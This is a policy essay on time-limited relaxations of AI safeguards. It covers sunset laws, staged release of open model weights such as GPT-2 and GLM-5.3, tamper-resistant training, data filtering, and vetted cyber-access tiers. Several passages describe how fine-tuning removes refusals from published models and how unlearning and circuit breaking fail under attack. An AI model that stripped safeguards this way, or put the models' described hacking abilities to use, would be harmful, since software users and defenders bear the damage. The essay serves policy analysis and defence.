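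Evidence from US states points the same way. In the 1970s many states set expiry dates for their agencies to make legislators review them. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's verdict that the states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. A more recent statistical study of state sunset laws is more favourable. Quandt, who co-wrote it, reports in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that expiry dates on agencies brought the most consistent gains, though these varied a lot between states. Quandt also reports that sunset laws work best when people believe the threat of expiry and when renewal is an active choice instead of a habit. By that standard, an hour and a half in a nearly empty chamber is a poor renewal process, and a president's notice is a worse one.

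### Whether an expiry date makes a bad relaxation easier to approve

Berman (2013) argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that a temporary power, such as one that Parliament renews for 25 years, can be worse than a permanent one. Legislators who are worried about a harsh security law insist on an expiry date, then let through a law that might otherwise have failed, expecting to correct it later in a calmer atmosphere. Berman finds that these laws have stayed in place without that correction, partly because legislators were wrong about how the world would change by the expiry date and partly because the president dominates counterterrorism policy.

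An Australian case fits the first half of this argument. In 2003 the government wanted special powers for ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, to question and detain people. According to AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016), the opposition's support depended on a clause ending the powers after three years, with a parliamentary committee reviewing them first. Parliament then extended the powers several times. It did not remove the power to detain people for questioning until 2020, although ASIO had never used it.

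Gersen disagrees that expiry dates generally have this effect. He sees no reason to think that legislators judge temporary laws less carefully than permanent ones, or that temporary laws are systematically worse for civil liberties. But he calls the record after 11 September mixed.

One of his doubts is whether lawmakers learn much from a temporary law, which is supposed to be one of its main benefits. In 2002 the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorist attacks for three years, which gave Congress time to find out what the insurance market needed. But insurers who knew the scheme was temporary may have behaved differently than they would have under a permanent one, so Congress may have learned the wrong lesson. Kysar (2011) doubts more broadly that expiry dates give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. An AI developer would have a similar difficulty. Hospitals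 that expect to lose a model in ninety days may not build it into their daily work. This limits their dependence on it, but the developer then learns little about how they would use it over several years.

The history of a US law with no expiry date seems to strengthen the case for having one. In September 2001 Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and anyone who had harboured them. Several members said that this limit on the targets was enough, and that Congress could revise the law later if necessary. Lauenroth reports that presidents have since invoked it nearly forty times, for operations in countries as far apart as Niger and Yemen. They also applied it to Islamic State, although most legal scholars thought it didn't cover that group. Lauenroth concludes that a time limit is much stronger than a limit on purpose, because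 a president can reinterpret a purpose. The argument about purposes is convincing, but it seems unlikely that Congress would have refused a renewal in, say, 2004.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the law would have passed without an expiry date. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1, so it would almost certainly have passed anyway, and the expiry dates were a gain. In Australia the date was a condition of the opposition's support, so Berman's objection is strong there. The same question arises when a developer's safety team refuses an open-ended relaxation but agrees to ninety days. The team should judge the request as one for two years if the relaxation is likely to last that long.

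### The arithmetic of repeated renewals

If each renewal of a temporary relaxation succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the relaxation has a pⁿ chance of surviving n renewals.

Suppose a temporary relaxation has the same probability p of being renewed at each vote, independent of earlier votes. With p = 0.8, it survives five renewals with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. If crisis conditions raise p to 0.97, that probability rises to 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86. The average number of successful renewals before the first refusal is p/(1 − p), which is 4 when p = 0.8 and about 32 when p = 0.97. If each renewal lasts a year, the relaxation is extended by an average of 4 years in the first case and about 32 in the second. The average grows this much because the chance of refusal at each vote falls from 0.2 to 0.03.

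This calculation assumes each renewal is independent of the last. But a real crisis can span several renewal dates, which changes the result even if the average chance of renewal stays the same. Suppose half of all renewal dates fall in a crisis, when p is 0.97, and half in quiet times, when p is 0.63, so that the average is still 0.8.

If crisis or quiet is settled independently at each date, the chance of surviving five renewals is again 0.33. If instead the same conditions last through all five dates, it is

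½ × 0.97⁵ + ½ × 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.48.

Over ten renewals the gap widens, to 0.11 against 0.37. A single refusal ends the relaxation, so its opponents need only one renewal date without a crisis. If crises occur independently at each renewal, opponents have a 97% chance of at least one such date in five, but if a crisis lasts throughout, they get none. The UK's 1974 act is closer to the case of a lasting crisis.

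Past renewals are also evidence that the next one will pass. In the example with lasting conditions, the chance of a first renewal is 0.8. After five renewals, the odds are about nine to one that there is a crisis, and the chance of a sixth renewal is 0.93. These figures assume that earlier renewals set no precedent. If they do, the chance of a sixth is higher.

Holding renewal votes more often makes a relaxation less likely to last, but the effect is small in a long crisis. If each vote has a 0.8 chance of renewing the relaxation, replacing one annual vote with four quarterly votes cuts its chance of lasting the year from 0.8 to 0.41. In a crisis that lasts all year, when each vote has a 0.97 chance of renewing it, the same change cuts that chance only from 0.97 to 0.89. More frequent votes may even make things worse if members stop turning up.

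In the previous section's example, c was the chance that someone stops the relaxation in the bad case. If the bad case is a crisis in which renewal has a 0.97 chance of passing, c is only 0.03, and the expiry date adds almost no protection. To raise c, a legislature or company has to make renewal harder, for instance by requiring a larger majority each time.

The model leaves out a lot, including chance events such as Bill Pulte's appointment, which nobody would have included in an estimate of p for Section 702. Such events make p less predictable over long periods. They can also happen during a crisis, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone relying on an expiry date.

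### AI laws that legislators postponed

In AI law, legislators have so far mostly delayed safeguards that had not yet taken effect. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, so in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or twelve months after for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Even without that confirmation, the duties would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI in those products.

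The European Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates, and the final law, adopted in 2026, uses the latest dates from the Commission's proposal. With fixed dates, nobody has to decide when the standards are good enough, and companies that help write the standards can't gain time by working slowly. But the Commission's version already limited how much time they could gain, so lawmakers gave up the chance of an earlier start, possibly by a year or so, mostly in return for certainty.

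The original deadline put pressure on the legislators, because if they had failed to agree, the duties would have started on 2 August 2026 whether or not the standards were ready. They responded by moving the date, and they can do so again in 2027. If the standards are still late by then, companies will make the same argument for a delay and can cite the first one as precedent.

Colorado postponed its AI Act and then replaced it before it took effect. The act, signed in May 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, starting on 1 February 2026. At a special session in August 2025, the legislature moved the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, it replaced the act with a narrower law due to start on 1 January 2027.

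Each of these decisions is defensible, since the first version had many critics, including the governor who signed it. But the case shows that delaying a rule carries a risk that an expiring power doesn't. When Section 702 expired, the government could return to the older, stricter surveillance rules. Colorado had no working rule to return to, and opponents used each delay to renegotiate what would eventually take effect.

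The proposed US moratorium on state AI laws would have suspended existing safeguards as well as future ones. The House version, passed in May 2025, would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes how supporters then renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In November 2025 Republicans tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, which became law without it. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order doesn't suspend those laws, so the pause never took effect.

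A five-year pause would have been temporary in form, since states could have enforced their laws again as soon as it ended. But Gersen argues that when an expiry date is far enough away, interested groups behave as if the law were permanent. Companies would have built products and signed contracts on the assumption that state rules didn't apply. States would have had little reason to train inspectors or update their laws, so when the pause ended, the laws they could enforce again would have been written for much older models.

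LawAI itself objects that nobody can settle so early who should regulate a new technology. It compares the moratorium to a decision about electricity made five or ten years after its invention, long before anyone knew that the country would need licensed electricians and rules for buried power lines. This is a good argument against a ten-year pause but a weaker one against a six-month pause, although a shorter pause would need renewing sooner and so would depend more on the renewal process.

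### When the law that expires is itself a protection

An expiry date ends whatever it is attached to, even a protection. Gersen gives the example of the US ban on certain assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 for ten years. Some members proposed making it permanent, but the proposals failed and the ban lapsed. Gun control supporters would then have needed a new law to restore it.

A case closer to AI is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with each other and the government. Companies are more willing to report a newly found flaw if the report can't be used against them. The act had wide support in both parties, but it expired at the end of September 2025, just as a budget dispute shut down much of the government. Congress revived it six weeks later in the bill that ended the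 shutdown. Lauenroth concedes that expiry dates allow a small minority, or gridlock alone, to end something that most members want to keep.

Congress later extended the act, but only to 30 September 2026. By then AI was finding far more software flaws. The Trump administration had set up Gold Eagle to sort reports of software vulnerabilities, relying on companies to report voluntarily. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a law firm's briefing from three weeks before the deadline, advised companies in the scheme to watch the expiry date, because losing the act's protection could change the risk of reporting a flaw.

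Legislators can avoid this problem when they loosen an AI safeguard by setting an expiry date only for the relaxation. If a law lets defenders use a less restricted model for a year and requires them to report misuse, only the permission should expire. Otherwise, if access continued under old contracts after the law lapsed, as surveillance did under Section 702, defenders would still have the model but would no longer have to report its misuse.

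## Releasing model weights in stages

A developer can close a user's account when permission to use a hosted model expires. But anyone who downloads published weights can run the model without an account, so an expiry date on the release would have no effect. Some developers therefore release weights in stages, which lets them stop partway.

### Why publication goes only one way

Once a developer puts a model's weights on a site such as Hugging Face, anyone can download the files, copy them to other disks and post them elsewhere. In early September 2026, soon after the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, the Hugging Face page *GLM-5.3* showed about 410,000 downloads in the previous month. The number of people who downloaded the model may be much smaller, because one person or automated system can download it many times, but even a few hundred copies would be too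 many to track down.

Running a large model takes expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000 in total. GLM-5.3 is nearly twice as large. Users can reduce the cost by renting chips or storing the weights less precisely. The GLM-5.3 page already listed 37 versions compressed this way, and the developer can't monitor any of them.

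A holder can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. This can stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. The framework was written jointly by Z.ai, which publishes model weights itself, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data for an ordinary purpose.

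Finally, once the weights are released, the developer can no longer fix the model for everyone, as it could on its own servers. It can only offer a corrected version, and an attacker who benefits from a flaw will keep the old one.

### What the publisher can still do

Solaiman and colleagues write that the publisher can limit malicious actors' access by removing the official copy. This probably works best in the first hours after release, before many people have saved the files.

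The developer can also stop issuing updates, so that the model gradually falls behind newer ones. But this mostly hurts honest users, who would have installed the fixes. A public warning is more useful, because companies that have built the model into their products can replace it or add their own filters. Ending the licence may give those companies a legal reason to stop using the model, though it won't stop people who are willing to break the law.

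Some developers mark their weights so that they can recognise altered copies. Tse and colleagues note that people can remove these marks with some effort, but the marks make anonymous misuse harder and can help investigators after an incident. Hosting sites can also look for dangerous variants and take them down. These measures reduce the harm somewhat, but they depend on other people's cooperation, and the people most likely to cause serious harm are the least likely to cooperate.

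### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI introduced staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It therefore published four versions over nine months, starting with the one that had the fewest parameters, or individual weights.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version published |
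|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

The stated aim, quoted by RUSI, was to give "people time to assess the properties of these models" and to evaluate the effects after each stage. OpenAI also shared the larger versions early with a few research partners. One group, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model.

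The main limit of staging is that stopping holds back only what the next model would add, and these scores show how small that addition can be. If the partners had found in October that GPT-2's text was dangerously persuasive, OpenAI could have withheld the full model. But the version it had published in August could not be recalled, and it was almost as persuasive, scoring only 0.19 points lower.

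Outsiders can also release a comparable model before the developer does. In August 2019, two recent computer science graduates announced that they had trained their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and published its weights. OpenAI had still not released the full model, but it no longer controlled whether the public had one like it.

It is also hard to know how much OpenAI could have learned from the early stages. A publisher can't watch people who run a model on their own machines, so seeing little misuse is weak evidence that little occurred. OpenAI did learn a good deal from its partners' experiments, but the partners could have done much of this work under private agreements before OpenAI published any weights. A developer would learn more about how people actually use a model by hosting it first and publishing the weights later.

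*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to start with a closed release or structured access, and to publish weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period. It is hard to decide how long that period should be.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had found that the model was unusually good at identifying and exploiting software flaws, and wanted two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims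 GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

During those two weeks, Z.ai could still have extended the tests, published a weaker version or kept the model on its own servers permanently. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after publication.

Two weeks was not long enough to discover everything that mattered. In late October the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This is possible because Firefox's developers publish the repaired code before the update reaches users. According to the research summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, each attack cost roughly $1,000 and the method worked for six Firefox releases. If Z.ai had still been hosting the only copies of the model, it could have responded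 with a classifier or account bans. With the weights public by October, Firefox's developers had to respond instead, for instance by shipping fixes sooner.

The two-week delay may also have given less protection than it seemed to. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. Z.ai had irreversibly released GLM-5.2's weights in June, and another company with enough money and skill could have used them to try something similar. That would have been much harder than downloading a finished model, so the delay still gave some protection.

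People disagree about how dangerous such models are. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with leading cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the warning with a joint US and UK government test of Kimi K3, another leading open model. Kimi K3 failed to carry out the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20. But in Z.ai's own tests on the same tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, so Kimi K3's result is only mildly reassuring about GLM-5.3.

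### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can't recall a published model, but they could try to publish one whose safeguards survive tampering. One approach, tamper-resistant training, adjusts a finished model so that later fine-tuning doesn't easily bring back the dangerous behaviour. Researchers measure the result partly by how many fine-tuning steps the safeguards withstand, where each step is one small update to the weights.

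According to *TamperBench* (2026), papers on these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. The papers also use different attacks and measures, which makes their claims hard to compare, so *TamperBench* provides a common set of tests and applies it to 21 open models, using nine kinds of tampering.

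Unlearning, a related approach, is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but it tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods.

Another idea is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, because a model can't recover knowledge it never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered the text with a program that flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used an AI system to review some of the flagged documents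 and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers then asked the models questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

Next, the researchers tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

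This is the strongest result so far, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge its limits. An attack of that length took only about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. Getting good training material may be harder. The dataset and test questions they used cost another team over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

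The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. All the models were small and fairly weak, so the results may not apply to a model the size of GLM-5.3.

Filtering seems to suit precise facts, such as how to handle a particular virus, better than general habits such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. It also suits cyber defence poorly, because a model needs knowledge of a type of flaw to repair it, and an attacker can use the same knowledge. Some researchers are trying to put dangerous abilities in a separate part of the model, which the developer could leave out when it publishes the rest. According to Tse and colleagues, this has worked only at small scale so far. *A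 Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, a company that publishes weights, describes research into whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence at all.

None of this makes a release recallable, but it can still make one worthwhile. In the earlier example, the bad case had a probability of 0.3 and meant a loss of 40. Suppose a published model can't be stopped, but better safeguards halve that loss to 20. The release is then worth 10 + 7 − 0.3 × 20 = 11, compared with 9.8 for a relaxation that somebody could stop but stops only half the time. This assumes that the safeguards don't change the benefits, but for a cyber defence model they probably would.

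### The case for publishing anyway

Open weights have real advantages, and some of them depend on the fact that nobody can take the model back.

The simplest reason to release weights is research. Researchers need them to study how a model works inside or how easily someone could remove its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues published their weights so that others could study how removing part of the training text changes a model's inner workings and behaviour. Outsiders with the weights can also check whether a developer's statements about its model are true, which matters more if only the developer would otherwise know.

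Having a copy of the weights also makes users more resilient. A hospital with its own copy can keep patient records in the building and go on working when its internet connection fails. It also knows that nobody will suddenly change the model. Hugging Face's investigators benefited from having their own copy of GLM-5.2 in July.

Defenders can also adapt a model to their own systems and share what they build. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Both could be right about different defenders, since most hospitals don't have engineers who can put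 a new model to use in a day, as Hugging Face does.

The argument about power became much more persuasive in June 2026, when one letter from the US Commerce Secretary led Anthropic to cut off all users of its two newest models. No official could have cut off people running GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. RUSI observes that the cutoff showed allied countries how quickly they could lose access, and that it may push other governments towards open models.

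Once a model's weights are published, no order can cut off its users, even when the order is reasonable. If the model turns out to help people make weapons, its developer can't stop them from using it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open release as creating permanent and widely distributed access, and concludes that developers should not release a model if they can't do it safely. The option value argument also supports waiting, since a developer can publish a closed model later but can't close a published one. But waiting has disadvantages too, and much of the burden falls on researchers and small companies without access to the best closed models.

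Developers often reply that their model adds little to what is already available. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biology questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. If people could already download an equally good model, holding back gpt-oss-120b would have prevented little harm.

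But every publisher can say this in turn. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, none looks like a serious step, but ten together may add up to one. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the combined effect. It's not obvious who would act on such a review, because a company that stopped alone would lose customers and the others could carry on.

### How far open models are behind

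The most capable closed models are usually better than any model people can download. The size of this gap limits how long a safeguard on a closed model can matter, because people it blocks can switch to an open model once an equally capable one exists.

Three organisations have measured the gap recently. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' hacking skills on short tasks and on long simulated attacks on networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Epoch AI has a general index that combines many tests, and a separate index for cyber skills.

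| Ability | Open model | Months behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI, May |
| General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 | CAISI, July |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | about 4 | CAISI, July |
| Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI, July |
| Cyber, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 | AISI, July |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI, October |

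AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up according to its tests. Epoch AI's October figure is at the high end of AISI's July range, but the two use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The true gap may be larger than any of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

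Suppose a developer launches a model and immediately lifts some safeguards for ninety days, then restores them on time. If open models are four to seven months behind, people will be able to download a comparable model one to four months after that. Restoring them is still useful, because software makers can use those months to fix flaws. But if officials spend three months arguing about an extension, the decision may hardly matter by the time they make it.

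The gap between open and closed models may not stay this size. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat them as quickly. A leading developer could also close the gap within hours by releasing the weights of its best model.

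### A government asks for open release

Suppose attackers are breaking into the control systems of water utilities. A government asks a leading developer to publish the weights of a model that is very good at finding and repairing flaws in those systems, so that every utility can use it at once. The government calls this an emergency measure. The developer wants to help, but also wants to be able to reverse the release if attackers start using the model too.

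It has several options short of full publication.

| Step | What the developer can take back | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the utilities' software itself and send them repairs | Any further scans | The repairs, and any leaked reports of flaws |
| Let vetted utilities use the model on its servers | Their access | Answers they have saved and skills they have learned |
| Publish a weaker model | Nothing it has published, but the stronger model is still private | The weaker model |
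| Lend the weights to approved utilities | The copies, if every utility deletes them | Any copy that has leaked |
| Publish the weights | The official download page | The model |

The first option may be enough for many utilities, and it can start the same day. Z.ai already offers something similar, scanning the code of open-source projects when their maintainers ask. By the time it announced GLM-5.3, it had listed more than 2,400 flaws in 269 projects. If attackers later became the bigger worry, the developer could stop scanning, which would mainly leave behind repaired pumps and a sensitive list of pumps that still need repair.

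Publishing the weights would help small utilities less than it seems. Few of them own $200,000 worth of chips or employ anyone who could set the model up. The rest would have to ask another company to host it, and the original developer might as well do that and keep its controls.

Larger utilities with isolated control systems have a better argument for holding their own copies of the weights. They may be unable to send data to an outside server, and they may not want to depend on a company that a government could order to end their access. The developer could lend them copies, but each new holder makes a leak more likely. If every utility has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 utilities, 50% with 70 and 95% with 300.

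Lending the weights is officially the last reversible step, since the developer can still ask for the copies back. In practice, the release may become irreversible during the loan, when someone at one of dozens of borrowing utilities copies the files to a personal laptop. Nobody would announce this, so the developer might go on planning to withdraw the weights after that had become impossible. The developer should therefore treat a wide loan as almost equivalent to publication, and keep the number of holders small enough to check on each one.

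Before a developer releases any weights, the government should test the open models that already exist. One of them may be good enough to protect a water pump, even if it is six months behind the best closed model, and using it would not require another irreversible release. If none is good enough, publishing the better model would also give attackers a new capability, so the developer has a stronger reason to keep it on its own servers.

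If the developer promises to publish the weights on a fixed date, the irreversible step happens by default, and anyone with doubts has to stop it in the middle of an emergency. A sunset clause has the opposite default, because the relaxation ends unless someone acts to extend it. The developer can make non-publication the default by promising only the current step and requiring a new decision, with evidence from that step, before each wider one. Officials facing a second wave of attacks would still press for publication, but they would have to persuade someone to agree to it, and the developer could offer to scan more utilities that same week.

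## Lifting safeguards for vetted users on the developer's own servers

In the water utilities example, the developer could most easily take back the two measures that kept the weights on its own servers: scanning the utilities' software itself, and letting vetted utilities use the model there. *Structured access*, a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford, made the general case for this arrangement. Its main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI text model that approved users could reach only through a web page or an API. OpenAI and Anthropic now use the same arrangement to loosen safeguards for some customers while keeping them for everyone else.

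### The argument for lending a tool

A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool they can use. Researchers worried about misuse had mostly asked which files and details to publish. Shevlane objects that there is no right amount to publish, because people who know too little about a model can't use it, and people who know enough to use it well can also misuse it.

Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. Shevlane sees a similar fault in GPT-2's staged release, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless writing.

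A developer that hosts a model can let people use it without giving them a copy. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. The developer decides who gets access and what it covers, and can revoke it later.

Lifting safeguards for vetted users requires two kinds of control. Controls on use, which can be software or procedures, limit what people do with the model. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want it for that purpose. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those limits by retraining the model or building a copy.

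Temporary relaxations depend mostly on the procedures that control who can use a model. A developer that has been refusing hospitals access can admit one during an emergency in March and end its access in June, although this won't help the hospital if the model never learned any medicine.

A developer can try something similar with copies on users' own machines, for instance by encrypting the weights or issuing a software key that stops working on a set date. Shevlane expects this to be less secure, and the developer can't watch what users do. Hosting also has drawbacks, since many university labs can't afford the servers and the company that runs them gains a lot of power over its users.

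### How a hospital would get a relaxation today

Suppose the hospital with the flawed software applies for looser cyber safeguards. Anthropic has offered three tiers through its Cyber Verification Program since October 2026. OpenAI has two, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real |
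| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, and writing the tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Most defensive work, including finding flaws and checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Advanced research on flaws, and testing whether attackers could exploit them |

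At Anthropic, the hospital would need Defense Access. An administrator applies for the hospital, proves their own identity, and gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number. The hospital must also confirm that its staff need more than a password to log in, and that it replaces its API keys (the passwords its software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

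The higher tiers have much stricter requirements. A company's own red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, must either have members with recognised certifications or provide evidence of its work, and the company must confirm that it runs background checks. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

On most business accounts, approval has no effect until an administrator attaches the permission to a workspace, a part of the account with its own list of users, as Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains. Classifiers then block fewer requests from that workspace, while other staff face the usual blocks. Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which a customer posted online in September, lists ransomware development and mass theft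 of data among the activities that Anthropic would still block.

By default, the hospital also has to let Anthropic keep its data. For Mythos models, Anthropic deletes it after thirty days in almost all cases. This protects privacy, but a review on day ninety would cover little that happened before day sixty. If an employee wrote attack code in week three and somebody misused it in week twelve, the record of who had asked for it would probably be gone.

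Anthropic would end the relaxation by withdrawing the permission on its own servers. The hospital wouldn't have to return or uninstall anything, and the ordinary classifiers would presumably apply to its next request.

### What ends the access automatically

Anthropic's published rules give no end date for a permission, so the hospital's access would continue on day ninety. The company reserves the right to withdraw access when it sees a violation of its policies. The September email gives a slightly different ground for withdrawal, activity outside the uses that the customer described in its application. That might apply to a hospital that repaired the flaw and then used the model for other work, but it wouldn't apply to one that kept its access without using it.

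Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor its earlier help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, gives an expiry date for access or the grounds for withdrawing it, though individual contracts may. According to the help page, a purchase alone can't guarantee access to the most permissive model, which should make it a little easier for OpenAI to refuse a large customer.

Yet Anthropic's software already ends access automatically for other reasons. In the two higher tiers, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses the relaxed safeguards in every workspace until it is back under the limit. A date can also end access. Defense Access will stop accepting API keys on 15 December 2026 in favour of more secure logins, and any workspace that still depends on keys will presumably lose the relaxation that day.

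Adding an expiry date to the permission itself would therefore probably be easy. Anthropic may have left it out because professional defenders need this access all the time, which is reasonable for a permanent programme. A hospital that needs help with one attack needs access only temporarily, but the published rules include no separate provision for such cases.

The seven-day limit on keys partly substitutes for an expiry date. In the earlier case where an attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks, it would have cut them off within a week unless they also stole the next key. But it doesn't end a relaxation, because the hospital can make itself a new key every week for years.

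Automatic conditions can also take effect during an emergency. A power company's red team might have 74 users when attackers break in. If an administrator adds two colleagues to help, all 76 people lose the relaxed model in the middle of the attack. The company can fix this in a minute by removing one person. An automatic rule is much easier to defend in a crisis if the customer can restore access without a new approval.

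### Changing the settings or training another model

Developers can make a hosted model more permissive either by changing the safeguards around it or by training a separate version that refuses less.

Anthropic mostly does the former. Its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks with its classifiers on, the model made no progress, though nobody tried to get round the classifiers. With the cyber safeguards lifted, the same model was the best hacker Anthropic knew of. The company can also lift the safeguards on only one subject. At the June launch, it planned to give some biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards.

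OpenAI uses both methods. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards around OpenAI's general model, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red originally gave customers GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further to refuse less often and do some security tasks better. OpenAI measured how often each version responded to requests for advanced and risky security work.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
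| GPT‑5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the previous permissive model | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards raised the share of requests completed by only half a percentage point, because the model still refused nearly all of the requests. Switching to the separately trained model raised it by another 93 points. OpenAI chose unusually risky requests for this test, so Blue may well make a bigger difference to ordinary defensive work.

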